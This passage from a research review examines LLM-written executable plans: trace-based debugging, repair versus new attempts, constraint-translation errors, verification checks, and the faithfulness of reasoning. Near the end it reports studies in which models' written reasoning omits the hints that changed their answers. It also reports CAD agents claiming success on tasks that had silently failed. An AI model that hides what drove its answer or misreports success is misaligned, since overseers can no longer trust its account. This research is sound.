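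They then tested VDebugger on three sets of questions about pictures and three sets of descriptions of objects to find in a picture. With a 7-billion-parameter code model, VDebugger raised the average score from 51.7 to 53.6. The largest gain was 3.2 points, on the question set GQA. LDB lowered the average on the same tasks, from 51.7 to 48.7 with the same model and from 54.1 to 48.3 with a 13-billion-parameter model.

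Wu and colleagues attribute LDB's losses to the small models, which had no training in debugging such programs. The absence of tests is another likely reason. On HumanEval, LDB debugs a program only after it has failed a test. A question about a picture has no expected answer to test against, so LDB can't tell which programs need changing and can spoil correct ones. Zhong and colleagues themselves describe correct test cases as mandatory for LDB and leave debugging without them an open question.

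Wu and colleagues did not compare VDebugger with new attempts, so part of its gain may come from simply trying again. They did, however, compare versions with and without the execution trace. Averaged over the six sets:

| | Without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the critic correctly judged right or wrong (%) | 66.5 | 74.1 |
| Wrong programs the refiner fixed (%) | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The trace helped the critic detect wrong programs but hardly helped the refiner fix them. On the counting questions, the critic improved from 56.3% to 72.1%, while the refiner fixed only about 10% of wrong programs with or without the trace. The critic also located errors fairly well, marking the right place in 74% of the 59 programs that the researchers checked by hand. Tyen and colleagues had concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle in prose reasoning, but for these visual programs,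 correcting mistakes seems to have been a greater obstacle than finding them.

### Resuming from the last valid state

RePoT repairs a plan from the first invalid move in its output, without looking for the line of code that produced it. It applies to puzzles in which a model writes a Python program that prints a list of moves. A simulator plays the moves and stops at the first invalid one, as in Kumar and Cohen's maze experiments. RePoT then calls the model once more, gives it the current state, the last four valid moves, the legal next moves and the simulator's error message, and asks for a program that prints the remaining moves.

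In *REPOT*, Mazaheri (2026) tested the method on 775 puzzles of four kinds, including Tower of Hanoi and rearranging stacks of blocks. In the control, the model started again from scratch if its first program failed, with no information about the failure. Both methods made at most two calls per puzzle. The four open models in the lower half of the table attempted 120 of the puzzles.

| Model | One attempt (%) | Second attempt from scratch (%) | RePoT (%) |
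|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 81.3 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning | 58.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.2 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.3 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 55.0 | 61.7 | 58.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 25.8 | 34.2 | 10.8 |

For GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning, RePoT gained 10.6 points over one attempt, but a plain second attempt gained 10.3. RePoT was clearly better than a second attempt for Gemini and Gemma, and clearly worse for Nemotron and for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The other four differences could be due to chance. Mazaheri also found that RePoT beat a single attempt on another set of block puzzles, but that test didn't include a second attempt from scratch, so it can't show whether knowing the error's location helped.

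A simplified version of Mazaheri's model shows what decides the contest. Let *q* be the share of puzzles where the first program fails but leaves valid moves worth keeping. On these puzzles, let *r* be the chance that resuming succeeds and *b* the chance that a new attempt succeeds. If the two methods do equally well on all other puzzles, RePoT's lead is

`q(r − b)`

Having many valid moves to keep therefore helps only if the model can continue from them more easily than it can start again.

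The two methods may also differ on the other puzzles. If the first move is invalid, RePoT has nothing to preserve, and an error message about a hopeless plan may mislead the model. On 226 puzzles where GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had failed at first under both methods, repair solved none and a new attempt solved 8.4%. On 112 such puzzles for Gemini, repair solved 17.9% and a new attempt solved 3.6%.

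Gemma's 15-point lead probably has another cause. In a variant of RePoT, the model resumed only if at least 15% of its moves were valid, and otherwise started again. Three of the four open models, including Gemma, resumed on only one to three of the 120 puzzles. Since Gemma's failed plans usually had few valid moves to keep, it probably benefited from something else in the repair prompt, such as the list of legal moves.

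### Recovering from an injected error

Mazaheri also tested how models recover from errors at a known place. The experimenter played roughly the first third of a correct solution, inserted one wrong move, and had the model take over. Mazaheri tested two models, both with reasoning, on 550 such errors under several conditions.

| What the model received or did | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4-mini (%) |
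|---|---|---|
| State after the error | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| State after the error, with an error message | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| Last valid state and the wrong move | 83.1 | 40.4 |
| The same, with the legal moves | 78.5 | 37.6 |
| One move at a time, with invalid moves rejected | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| RePoT, resuming from the last valid state | 80.7 | 59.6 |
| RePoT, without the list of recent moves | 76.9 | 53.8 |
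| RePoT, starting again from the beginning | 82.4 | 94.5 |

Mazaheri concludes that information about the last valid state is what matters. The large gap between the second and third rows supports this, although the fifth row shows that a checker guarding every move isn't enough by itself. The last row is less favorable to RePoT, since starting again beat resuming by 35 points with GPT-5.4-mini. The model still had the information about the valid state when it started again, and no reported condition tests a fresh start without that information, so a fresh start might have done as well without it.

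A puzzle can be harder to solve from a position partway through than from the start. The standard program for Tower of Hanoi, for example, is written for the case where all the discs start on one peg. Keeping a clean prefix saves the work already done, but may leave the model with a less familiar problem.

### Traces compared with new programs

Adnan and Kuhn compared execution traces directly with new attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on HumanEval, BigCodeBench (which has 1,140 tasks) and 175 algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model first wrote a program and had up to five chances to repair it using error messages. They then continued only with tasks that still ended in an assertion failure.

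For these remaining tasks, they tried three methods, each with at most six model calls. In the first, the model wrote six independent programs. In the second, it wrote a new program and repaired it up to five times using a trace of the first failing test. The third was the same as the second, but with a trace of every failing test. Each trace appeared as comments in the program, with every value beside the line that produced it. The prompt also gave the failing input, expected output and actual output.

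The table combines the results of the four models.

| Benchmark | Leftover tasks | Solved by new programs | Solved with one trace | Solved with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.8%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

In their abstract and conclusion, Adnan and Kuhn give 26.7% for one trace on BigCodeBench, but they don't explain why their table gives 29.5%. The table's figure fits their other results. The counts for the four models add up to 299, and adding these to the tasks already solved gives the overall accuracy they report, 78.4%. A rate of 26.7% would mean 271 tasks and an accuracy of 77.8%.

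On BigCodeBench, showing a model one trace worked better than having it write new programs. This held for every model, and the gap grew with model size. The success rates were 29% with a trace and 26% with new programs for the 7B model, and 27% and 16% for the 72B model. Larger models leave harder tasks unsolved, and Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it receives new information. With one trace, 8% of repair attempts returned exactly the same code, compared with 28% under the original error messages.

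But not all of the 299 successes came from traces. The first program in each trace run was a new attempt made without a trace, and it passed on 9.5% of the leftover tasks, which accounts for about a third of those successes. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy was 78.4% with one trace and 76.8% with new programs, a modest difference. Both methods were also given the same number of calls, but prompts for new programs are shorter, so a comparison using the same amount of text would have allowed more new programs.

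The experiment did not include a second run of error-message repair on the same tasks, which would have been a useful control. These are the tasks that method had failed, so its score on them is zero by definition, but it might have solved some on another try. A second run would have shown the model the expected output, as the trace runs did but generating new programs did not. Without this control, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the trace from the benefit of seeing the expected output.

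### Hidden tests and wrong methods

On LiveCodeBench, new programs solved slightly more tasks than traces did, though the difference could be due to chance. Traces didn't help partly because some of the tests are hidden. When a program fails a hidden test, the model gets only a notice of the failure, with no input, output or trace. In 27.8% of the leftover tasks, the program from error-message repair failed only hidden tests.

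However, hidden tests can't be the whole explanation. Adnan and Kuhn also scored the programs on the public tests alone, where the model sees the failing input and gets a trace. With one trace, 28.5% of the leftover tasks passed, hardly more than the 27.8% with error messages. With all traces, 26.5% passed.

Adnan and Kuhn suggest that programs for competition problems more often fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm or misread a constraint. A trace of such a program provides little useful information, whereas the model might choose another method in a new attempt. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they did not label the causes of the failures.

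### Why one trace did better than several

Models solved more tasks with one trace than with all traces on each of the three benchmarks, probably because longer prompts distract them. The share of replies that mentioned a trace fell from 25% with one trace to 19% with several on BigCodeBench, and from 32% to 15% on HumanEval. But the 32B model solved 66 BigCodeBench tasks with all traces and 63 with one. Adnan and Kuhn ran each setting only once.

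They also worked out when a trace pays for itself. If it makes each call *ρ* times as long, it has to cut the number of calls by at least

`1 − 1/ρ`

Using one trace made calls 1.15 to 1.21 times as long, so the number of calls had to fall by 13% to 17% to keep the total amount of text from rising. Compared with the original error-message repair, it fell by about 16% on BigCodeBench and 30% on HumanEval, and the total amount of text fell on both. On LiveCodeBench the number of calls fell by only 3%, so the total rose. Using all traces made calls 1.5 to 1.7 times as long, and the number of calls never fell enough to offset the added length.

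Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, found a similar pattern. Prompts that led to failed repairs had longer traces than prompts that led to correct ones on two of their three datasets, but shorter traces on the third. Length may not be the cause, since harder programs probably produce longer traces. But when the researchers had a model condense the traces first, the results became more consistent.

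A short trace can be very informative. In one of the paper's examples, a search function should return 6 but returns nothing, because it defines a helper to do the searching and never calls it. The trace is only a few lines long and shows the function defining the helper and then returning at once. A slice couldn't have contained the missing call, but a reader of this trace can see that the search never began.

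### Which models can use a trace

Haque and colleagues compared prompts containing a failing test with prompts that added a trace of that test. The trace raised the share of correct repairs in only two of six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 produced fewer correct repairs with the trace on all three datasets. On HumanEval, LDB gained 9.1 points with GPT-3.5 but only 0.6 with StarCoder, a much weaker model. These comparisons between models can't isolate the ability to read a trace, because stronger models are also better at writing the correction.

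Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, report the largest benefit from traces. In their system, one agent adds print statements at places that seem relevant to the failure, a second reads the output and plans a repair, and a third rewrites the code. The system also keeps a record of failed repairs and returns to the best earlier version when a new one is worse. They removed parts of the system in turn and measured accuracy on BigCodeBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

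| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no repair | 53.8 |
| Repair from test failures, without analysis or traces | 75.1 |
| Repair with analysis, without traces | 78.5 |
| Full system with traces | 89.0 |

The versions with and without traces both received the test failures, so this comparison has the control that Adnan and Kuhn's experiment lacks. The traces added 10.5 points, less than half of what repeated repair added without them.

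TraceCoder also outperformed writing new programs independently. On ClassEval, where the model has to write a whole class of related functions, TraceCoder solved 82% of tasks. Taking the best of six independent programs solved 55%, and taking the best of fifteen, which used about as much text as TraceCoder, solved 58%. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, TraceCoder's lead over the best of six was only about one point. A likely reason for the difference is that a long program takes more work to write again and has more places for mistakes.

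Both Huang and colleagues and Adnan and Kuhn found that traces helped on BigCodeBench, but by different amounts. They used different models, and Adnan and Kuhn tested only tasks that were still unsolved after five repair attempts. TraceCoder also prints only selected values, which may have made the important ones easier to find than in a long record.

### Repairing the notebook plan

Fault B is the kind of error that a trace should help to repair. Given a test with an expected profit of $65, a capable model could use the recorded values to find the wrong variable in line 5 and change only that name. It could also rewrite the whole plan with little extra work, because the plan has only six calculation lines.

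In Fault C, the misread discount, the same test would show that the answer is wrong, but the recorded price of $1 matches the model's reading of the discount. A model that keeps this reading may then look for an error in the calculations and change a correct line. A new attempt would be better than a repair unless the model always misreads the phrase.

New attempts depend on tests as much as repair does, because in these experiments a task counts as solved if any one of several programs passes, and only the tests show which one that is. In RePoT, the simulator supplies the rules of the puzzle and checks whether the goal has been reached. A word problem usually comes with neither a simulator nor an expected answer, so if a plan runs and prints $105, nothing triggers a repair, even if that answer is wrong.

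## Errors that a successful run does not reveal

In Fault C, the misread discount, every calculation is correct, and the program runs without an error and prints a profit of $20. The interpreter runs the code without access to the question, so it cannot detect that the program solves a different problem.

### Wrong values and wrong logic

Chen and colleagues gave early figures for such errors in 2022. They read 198 failed programs that Codex had written for TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and the text around them. In 47% of the failures, the program gave a variable the wrong value but calculated correctly. In 33%, the values were right but the calculation was wrong for the question. Another 15% had both problems, and in the last 5% the researchers thought the program's answer was correct. By this division, Fault C is a value error and Fault B is a logic error. The figures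 describe one old model on documents full of similar numbers, so they are mainly of historical interest.

An interpreter removes errors of execution, such as Fault A, but not errors in parsing the question or planning the steps. In SatLM, Ye and colleagues' system, the model writes the facts of the question as formulas, such as `price_rest == price_full - discount`, and a solver program works out both the steps and the result. The solver guarantees that its answer follows from the formulas, so it removes planning errors too. Parsing errors remain because the solver uses whatever formulas the model writes, including wrong ones such as `price_rest == 1`.

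Unlike an interpreter, a solver can also warn that the formulas contradict each other or that they allow several answers. The table shows how often each system gave a wrong answer and how often the solver gave one of these warnings, as percentages of all questions.

| Questions | Wrong answer, Python | Wrong answer, solver | Warning from solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 25.7 | 21.2 | 4.9 |
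| Word problems needing systems of equations | 52.5 | 20.6 | 7.4 |
| Family relationships | 21.0 | 7.7 | 20.5 |

The solver cut wrong answers by more than half on the two harder sets, but only by about a sixth on ordinary word problems, which need little planning. On those problems, three-quarters of SatLM's failures were wrong answers given without warning. Since the solver doesn't make mistakes, nearly all of these wrong answers must come from the translation.

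### Translation errors in constraint problems

Many practical problems consist of conditions that a solution must meet, called constraints. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, had models write programs to schedule meetings, plan trips and solve logic puzzles. They annotated 80 programs by hand, half from Qwen3 and half from GPT-5, and sorted the semantic errors into three categories. A program could leave out a constraint, state one wrongly, or define or call the solver wrongly.

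Most of the errors were wrongly stated constraints, which made up 95% of errors for Qwen3. Amonkar and colleagues describe the other two categories as "much less common" and give no figures for them. They put more weight on missing constraints in their introduction and conclusion, which doesn't fit this count. Some errors were simple misreadings, such as a time of 9:16 where the problem gave 9:18.

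The models could revise a program up to five times, but only if it crashed or found no plan. Revision removed most of the crashes, but it could not help with a wrong plan because the model got no feedback that the plan was wrong. The programs also did worse on problems with more constraints. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the success rate on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was less than half the rate on the 20% with the fewest.

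Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, report a larger audit of three newer models, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. They examined 750 wrong answers that Python programs calling a solver gave to 12 routing, matching and puzzle problems, and found that every one came from a mistranslation.

| Cause | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint left out | 38 | The program states seven of nine conditions |
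| Answer in a form the checker rejects | 36 | An unmatched pair in a kidney exchange appears as its own match |
| Template from a similar problem | 16 | A route has to visit every city, though the problem allows skipping some |
| Special value misread | 10 | A fuel cost of 0 means a free move, but the program treats it as no road |

The researchers assigned causes to whole problems, so these shares depend more on 12 judgements than on 750. The second category is also partly the benchmark's fault, because the problem descriptions often didn't specify how to write an unmatched pair or an unused item. Some of these answers may have been right in substance. Omitted constraints account for 59% of the errors outside this category.

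The two studies therefore disagree about whether models more often misstate constraints or omit them, perhaps because they used different kinds of problems. Scheduling questions contain many times and durations to copy, whereas the descriptions in the second study often spread four to ten constraints over several paragraphs. Neither study gives a rate that would hold for other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also had the models write the whole search in plain Python, without a solver. Between 14% and 39% of the answers these programs returned were wrong, depending on the model. With MiniZinc, a language designed for stating constraints, 8% to 11% were wrong, although the models produced fewer answers overall. Some of the Python programs returned an answer even when their search had failed. One had to fit squares into a larger square, and if it ran out of search steps, it returned a layout with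 every square in the same corner. The layout had the right format, so the run looked successful.

### Why a missing constraint has no line to point to

Suppose a shop has $60 to spend on notebooks at $3 each and pens at $2 each. It needs at least 10 notebooks and wants as many items as possible. The best purchase is 10 notebooks and 15 pens, or 25 items. If the program leaves out the minimum, the solver returns 30 pens and no notebooks and reports that this is optimal, which is true for the problem as written in the program.

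Every line of this program is correct, and the trace shows only that 30 pens cost exactly $60. The error is a missing constraint. If a calculation were missing, the error could be located at the later step that needed its result, but no later line uses the result of a constraint. The missing constraint could be added almost anywhere before the call to the solver.

Let F be the set of purchases that the question allows and G the set that the program allows. Leaving out a constraint can only enlarge the set, so

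`F ⊆ G`

The solver picks the best purchase in G, and the answer is right if that purchase also lies in F. If pens cost $4 instead of $2, the best purchase is 20 notebooks, with or without the minimum. The faulty program would then give the right answer and pass a test that used those prices.

In *IR2Solve* (2026), a system that translates descriptions into optimisation programs, 6.6% of programs ran but gave the wrong optimum. Counts of wrong answers miss some faulty programs because, as the paper warns, a program can match the correct optimum while allowing different solutions.

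Some constraints are hard to translate because nobody stated them. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on real business problems, reports that the constraints agents omit are often implicit business requirements. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives a software example in which the written requirements for a storage system omit the need to store the values users supply. The test values are predictable, so a program could pass by regenerating them instead of storing them. Even a machine-checked proof would not reveal this error, since it would only show that the program meets the incomplete requirements.

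### Steps the interpreter cannot look inside

Some lines call another model, and the interpreter can only record what that model returns. Wu and colleagues examined programs that answer questions about pictures by calling vision models. In 100 examples from each of three datasets, they attributed 58% of the errors to the program's logic, with a range of 49% to 62% across the datasets. The other 42% were either mistakes by the vision models or correct answers that differed from the one in the dataset.

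Among programs that gave the right answer, 13% to 19% were still wrong in three of the four datasets checked. The figure was 40% in the fourth because its questions have only two possible answers, so a wrong program can easily produce the right one.

Suppose the question is whether the skier's jacket is red. The picture shows a skier in a red jacket on the left and a blue rucksack in the snow on the right.

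```python
box = detect("jacket")                        # line 1: a box on the right
colour = ask(box, "What colour is this?")     # line 2: "blue"
answer = "yes" if colour == "red" else "no"   # line 3: "no"
```

The vision model has put the box around the rucksack. Line 2 correctly identifies the rucksack as blue, and the result of line 3 follows from that. A reader can't find the error from the trace alone, but drawing the box on the picture immediately shows that line 1 returned a bad value.

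The search then stops because the vision model has no named intermediate values to inspect. It may have missed the jacket because of the light or the angle, or because its training data included few such jackets, and the trace doesn't show which.

The same trace could also come from a different fault. Suppose the picture shows two skiers, one in a red jacket on the left and one in a blue jacket on the right, and the question asks about the skier on the left. In this case the vision model found a real jacket, and the error is in the program, which didn't specify which skier's jacket to find. A reader has to look at the picture to know whether to change the program or distrust the vision model.

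Wu and colleagues found that VDebugger, their trained debugger, occasionally recovered from a vision model's mistake by changing how the program made the request. In the skiing example, the program could find the skier first and then look for a jacket only in that part of the picture. VDebugger receives text but not the picture, so it can detect a bad value only if that value looks odd beside the others.

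Errors are even harder to locate when calls vary between runs. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and a web search may return new pages. Suppose `detect` finds the jacket in 80% of runs. If someone responds to a failure by making an irrelevant change to line 2 and rerunning the program, the failure will disappear 80% of the time, and they will wrongly blame line 2. If a program makes five such calls that fail independently, all five will succeed in only 33% of runs, and a different call may fail each time.

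Saving the value that each call returned and replaying it while testing other lines keeps the failure reproducible, but it doesn't show how often the call goes wrong. Measuring that requires repeated calls, which take time and cost money. If a model misreads a picture for a consistent reason, it will give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the call won't reveal the error.

### Tasks that resist code

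Chen and colleagues conjectured that programs suit problems with a lot of calculation or symbol manipulation, and are not the best choice for commonsense questions. They did not test this, and a result from Ye and colleagues complicates it. On BoardgameQA, a set of logic puzzles that need background knowledge (for example, that red is a primary colour), SatLM answered 79.4% of questions correctly, and chain-of-thought prompting 60.7%. A task that needs common sense can evidently still benefit from code, as long as the answer follows from rules once the facts are stated. But the model supplies the background facts while it writes the formulas, and the solver does not check whether they are true.

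Code helps less when the difficulty lies in a single judgement. A program that decides whether an apology is sincere might consist of one call, `is_sincere(apology)`, which a language model or a person has to answer. The trace would record `True` or `False` without the reasons. Splitting the function into `admits_fault` and `offers_remedy` would let a reader check each part. However, an apology can do both and still be insincere, so combining the answers would take as much judgement as the original question. Open-ended writing has the same problem. A program can check an essay's length or look for a required topic, but `write_introduction` has no expected value to compare with its output.

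A program can encode only one reading of an ambiguous phrase. In the notebook problem, "$1 off" could conceivably mean a dollar off the whole batch of 15. The batch would then bring in 15 × 5 − 1 = $74, and the profit would be $79 instead of $65. Programs for both readings run, and a solver would not warn of multiple answers, because each reading leads to exactly one. *OptiLoop* (2026), a study of optimisation agents, attributes some of the agents' remaining errors to texts that allow several plausible formalisations.

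Preferences raise a similar difficulty, since a program must assign each one a weight. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, tested this with published nurse-scheduling problems in which every broken request carries a numerical penalty. They replaced the penalties 1, 2, 3 and 100 with "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious". Models had to choose their own penalties, and the researchers scored the resulting schedules with the original ones.

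With the original penalties, breaking one "far more serious" request adds 100 to the total penalty, and breaking ten slight preferences adds 10. If a model sets the serious penalty at 5, the solver will break the serious request to satisfy the ten slight ones and report the schedule as optimal. Goel and colleagues had the model write a structured description of each problem, which ordinary software then turned into solver code. Across all their problems with preferences, this method reached 88.5% accuracy, against 84.8% for the best alternative. It came first on three of the four problem sets. The exception was nurse scheduling, which has only 15 problems.

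### Assertions and enforced checks

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) argues that a check should observe a result through a different code path from the one that produced it, because the process that created a defect often cannot detect it. A check for translation errors also needs an independent reading of the question, and the remedies differ mainly in the source of that reading.

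An assertion is a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. In the shopping program, `assert notebooks >= 10` would have exposed the missing minimum. But this assertion is the missing constraint itself, and a model that left the minimum out of the program may well leave it out of the assertions too. A more general assertion avoids this problem but can raise false alarms. For Fault C, `assert price_rest > price_full / 2` would stop the program because of the $1 price, but it would also stop a correct program for a clearance sale.

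Assertions written by a model can be wrong too. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), a model translated descriptions of hardware into assertions, and a checking tool tested them against the designs. With feedback from the tool, the model corrected 59.3% of the syntax failures. The tool showed at least one assertion to be false in 101 cases, and the model fully recovered in only 20 of those cases. When an assertion fails, the fault may therefore lie in either the assertion or what it checks.

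Checks also help more when an agent cannot skip them. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports on agents that build computer-aided designs. With one attempt and no enforced check, agents claimed success 153 times out of 156, and 22 of the attempts were silent failures. Two set-ups with enforced checks had 5 and 4 silent failures in 156 attempts each. The first also gave agents feedback and let them try again, so the researchers repeated it with the same feedback but without enforcement. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that the enforced check contributed more than the chance to try again.

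### Testing how the answer responds to changes

In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) test programs without a known answer. They change a number in the question, run the program again, and check whether the result moves in the right direction. For example, a bigger budget should never make the best plan worse.

This kind of test can catch Fault C. If the discount rises from $1 to $2, the shop earns less, and the correct profit falls from $65 to $50. The faulty program treats the discount as a price, so its profit rises from $20 to $35. The test can also catch the missing minimum. If the shop needs 1,000 notebooks, no purchase is possible for $60, but the faulty program still returns 30 pens.

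Li and Hai's tests flagged none of 326 correct programs, and no correct program in several other collections. An earlier method, which flags a program if its answer moves by less than a fixed amount, flagged 54.9% of the same correct programs. Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of errors of the main kinds, and 40.4% of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged. A full set of tests takes about 25 solver runs, each lasting milliseconds.

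The guarantee against false alarms depends on knowing each number's role, such as whether it is a cost or a limit. In practice, a language model has to extract these roles from the text. When Li and Hai tried this, they examined every flagged program whose answer was correct, and only 23.2% of those flags pointed to a real defect. A further check removed most of the false alarms caused by badly extracted roles. A model that reads "$1 off" as a price would also label the number as a price, so the test would check that profit rises and miss the error. The tests also miss any constraint that never affects the answer in the cases tested.

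Checking units of measurement is simpler but catches fewer errors. It would reject a line that adds notebooks to dollars but pass Fault C, because a price and a discount are both in dollars. Someone also has to attach a unit to every variable. Li and Hai prove that if a program consistently misconverts one number, no test that changes only that number can reveal the error. Swapping all the numbers of two interchangeable products can, however, reveal it. The total should stay the same, but it will usually change if the program has one product's price in the wrong unit.

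### Restating the program in words

A description of what a program does may reveal a misreading of the question that is hard to see in the code. For Fault C, the description would include the statement that the shop sells the remaining 15 notebooks for $1 each, and a person who had the question to compare it with would probably object.

However, the description has to be accurate. *SpecLoop* (2026) shows one way to test this for hardware designs. A model describes the design in words, a second step rebuilds the design from the description alone, and a checking tool compares the two designs. In one example, the model wrote that a counter resets immediately, when it actually waits for the next clock signal. The rebuilt counter reset immediately, the tool reported the mismatch, and the model corrected its description.

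This procedure confirms that the description matches the code. Someone still has to compare the description with the question, and rebuilding and comparing the programs takes extra work. Hiding the question from the model that writes the description would also be safer, because a model that sees the question may describe the program the question calls for instead of the one it was given.

### Comparing independent programs

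If two programs written for the same question give different answers, at least one program is wrong. Chen and colleagues took this further by sampling 40 programs for each question and choosing the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 80.0% on grade-school problems, but only from 69.0% to 70.2% on TAT-QA, where most of the errors they had found were wrong values. Voting will not remove such an error if the model tends to take the same wrong number from a table each time.

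Using different models may not make the programs independent either. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, all three models gave wrong answers on five of the 12 problems. On one of them, a puzzle about placing coins on a grid, each model failed 25 times. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 also both made the mistake of forcing a route through every city, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

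Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare a program with a mathematical statement of the same problem rather than with a second program. A solver looks for a solution that one version allows and the other forbids. If the mathematics includes the minimum of 10 notebooks and the code doesn't, the solver could return 30 pens and no notebooks as a counterexample. This reveals the omission and links it to a particular line of the mathematics.

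On 3,034 problems, with models of six sizes, repairs based on these comparisons raised the share of matching pairs from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that both matched and gave the correct answer rose much less, from 25.2% to 40.2%. So after the repairs, the mathematics and the code matched but the answer was wrong in almost half of all cases. Zhang and colleagues can also check both versions against requirements taken from the question, but only those that their system successfully translates into formulas.

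## What an executable plan shows about the model's own reasoning

In Fault B, the execution trace shows that the answer of $105 came from multiplying 25 by 4 in line 5, but not why the model wrote `sold_full` there instead of `rest`.

Calling an executable plan transparent could mean that the code produced the answer, that it records how the model arrived at its plan, or that it describes the computation inside the neural network. Each is a kind of faithfulness, but running the code establishes only the first. That is enough to find and correct the error in line 5, but not to tell what led the model to make it or whether the model will make it again on the next question.

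### What running the code guarantees

Lyu and colleagues distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. Prose can be plausible without being faithful. In one of their examples, John has 13 lego sets, sells some at $15 each, buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. Asked how many sets he still has, the model calculated 13 × 15 = 195, 8 × 20 = 160 and 195 + 5 = 200, and then answered 0. A reader can find mistakes in these steps but can't trace the 0 to any of them.

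"Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" describes a system in which a separate program runs the model's code to get the answer. A reader can therefore trace every answer through the code, a property the paper calls "faithful-by-construction". Running the code also matters for accuracy, as it did with PAL. Without this step, the system's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 percentage points.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a model's written reasoning can fail to match its answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, a model wrongly calculates the third side as 16, but then adds the correct length, 13, and gives the right answer, 30. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33. A program can't silently correct an error like this. If the variable `hypotenuse` holds 16, the next line adds 16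 and the program returns 33. That answer is worse than the model's 30, but the code shows accurately how it was produced, so a reader can trace the error to the faulty line.

Deleting a step also affects written explanations and executable plans differently. Barez and colleagues report that Lanham and colleagues removed the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answered 12, so the step apparently had little effect. Barez and colleagues add that such tests are hard to interpret because an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. Deleting line 5 of the notebook plan, by contrast, would make Python stop at line 6.

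### The step from question to code

The guarantee begins only once the code exists. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this themselves, writing that the translation stage "is still opaque".

The numbered sub-questions in Lyu and colleagues' programs make the translation into code look more transparent than it is. They are comments, which the interpreter skips, and in the main experiments nothing forced the code to match them. Of the 100 GSM8K errors the researchers examined, 49 involved a wrong sub-question, and they point out that a person who can't program could often fix such an error by editing the comment. In another 24, the sub-question was right but the code failed to answer it, so someone reading only the comments would have missed the error. The researchers chose the 100 errors for variety, so these proportions are rough.

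It is also unclear whether the comments guide the model as it writes the code. When Lyu and colleagues removed all comments from the examples in the prompt, accuracy barely changed on three of four question sets but fell sharply on the fourth, which concerned family relationships.

One of their examples shows that a program can leave the real reason for an answer unclear. The model is asked whether a pear would sink in water. It first writes in comments that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1. It then states both figures as facts in a logic language, with a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser, and the solver returns "no". The model may have recalled the densities and left the conclusion to the solver, or it may have recalled that pears float and supplied a density to match. The program looks the same in both cases, and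 any pear density below 1 would have given the same answer.

A model could arrive at Fault B in a similar way. Suppose the notebook problem ends with the remark that an accountant believes the profit is $105. A model that accepted this could look for a formula that gives 105, and using `sold_full * price_rest` in line 5 would work. The interpreter would compute every value in the trace, including the $105, but nothing in the code would mention the accountant.

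### How often prose omits what drove the answer

Researchers have measured this kind of omission in prose by planting hints. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

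In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a reasoning model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models.

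Young used 498 questions with four options each. Every model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. Five kinds of hint added text, and these were influential in 10,276 runs. The sixth reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

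| What the hint contained | Runs in which the hint changed the answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
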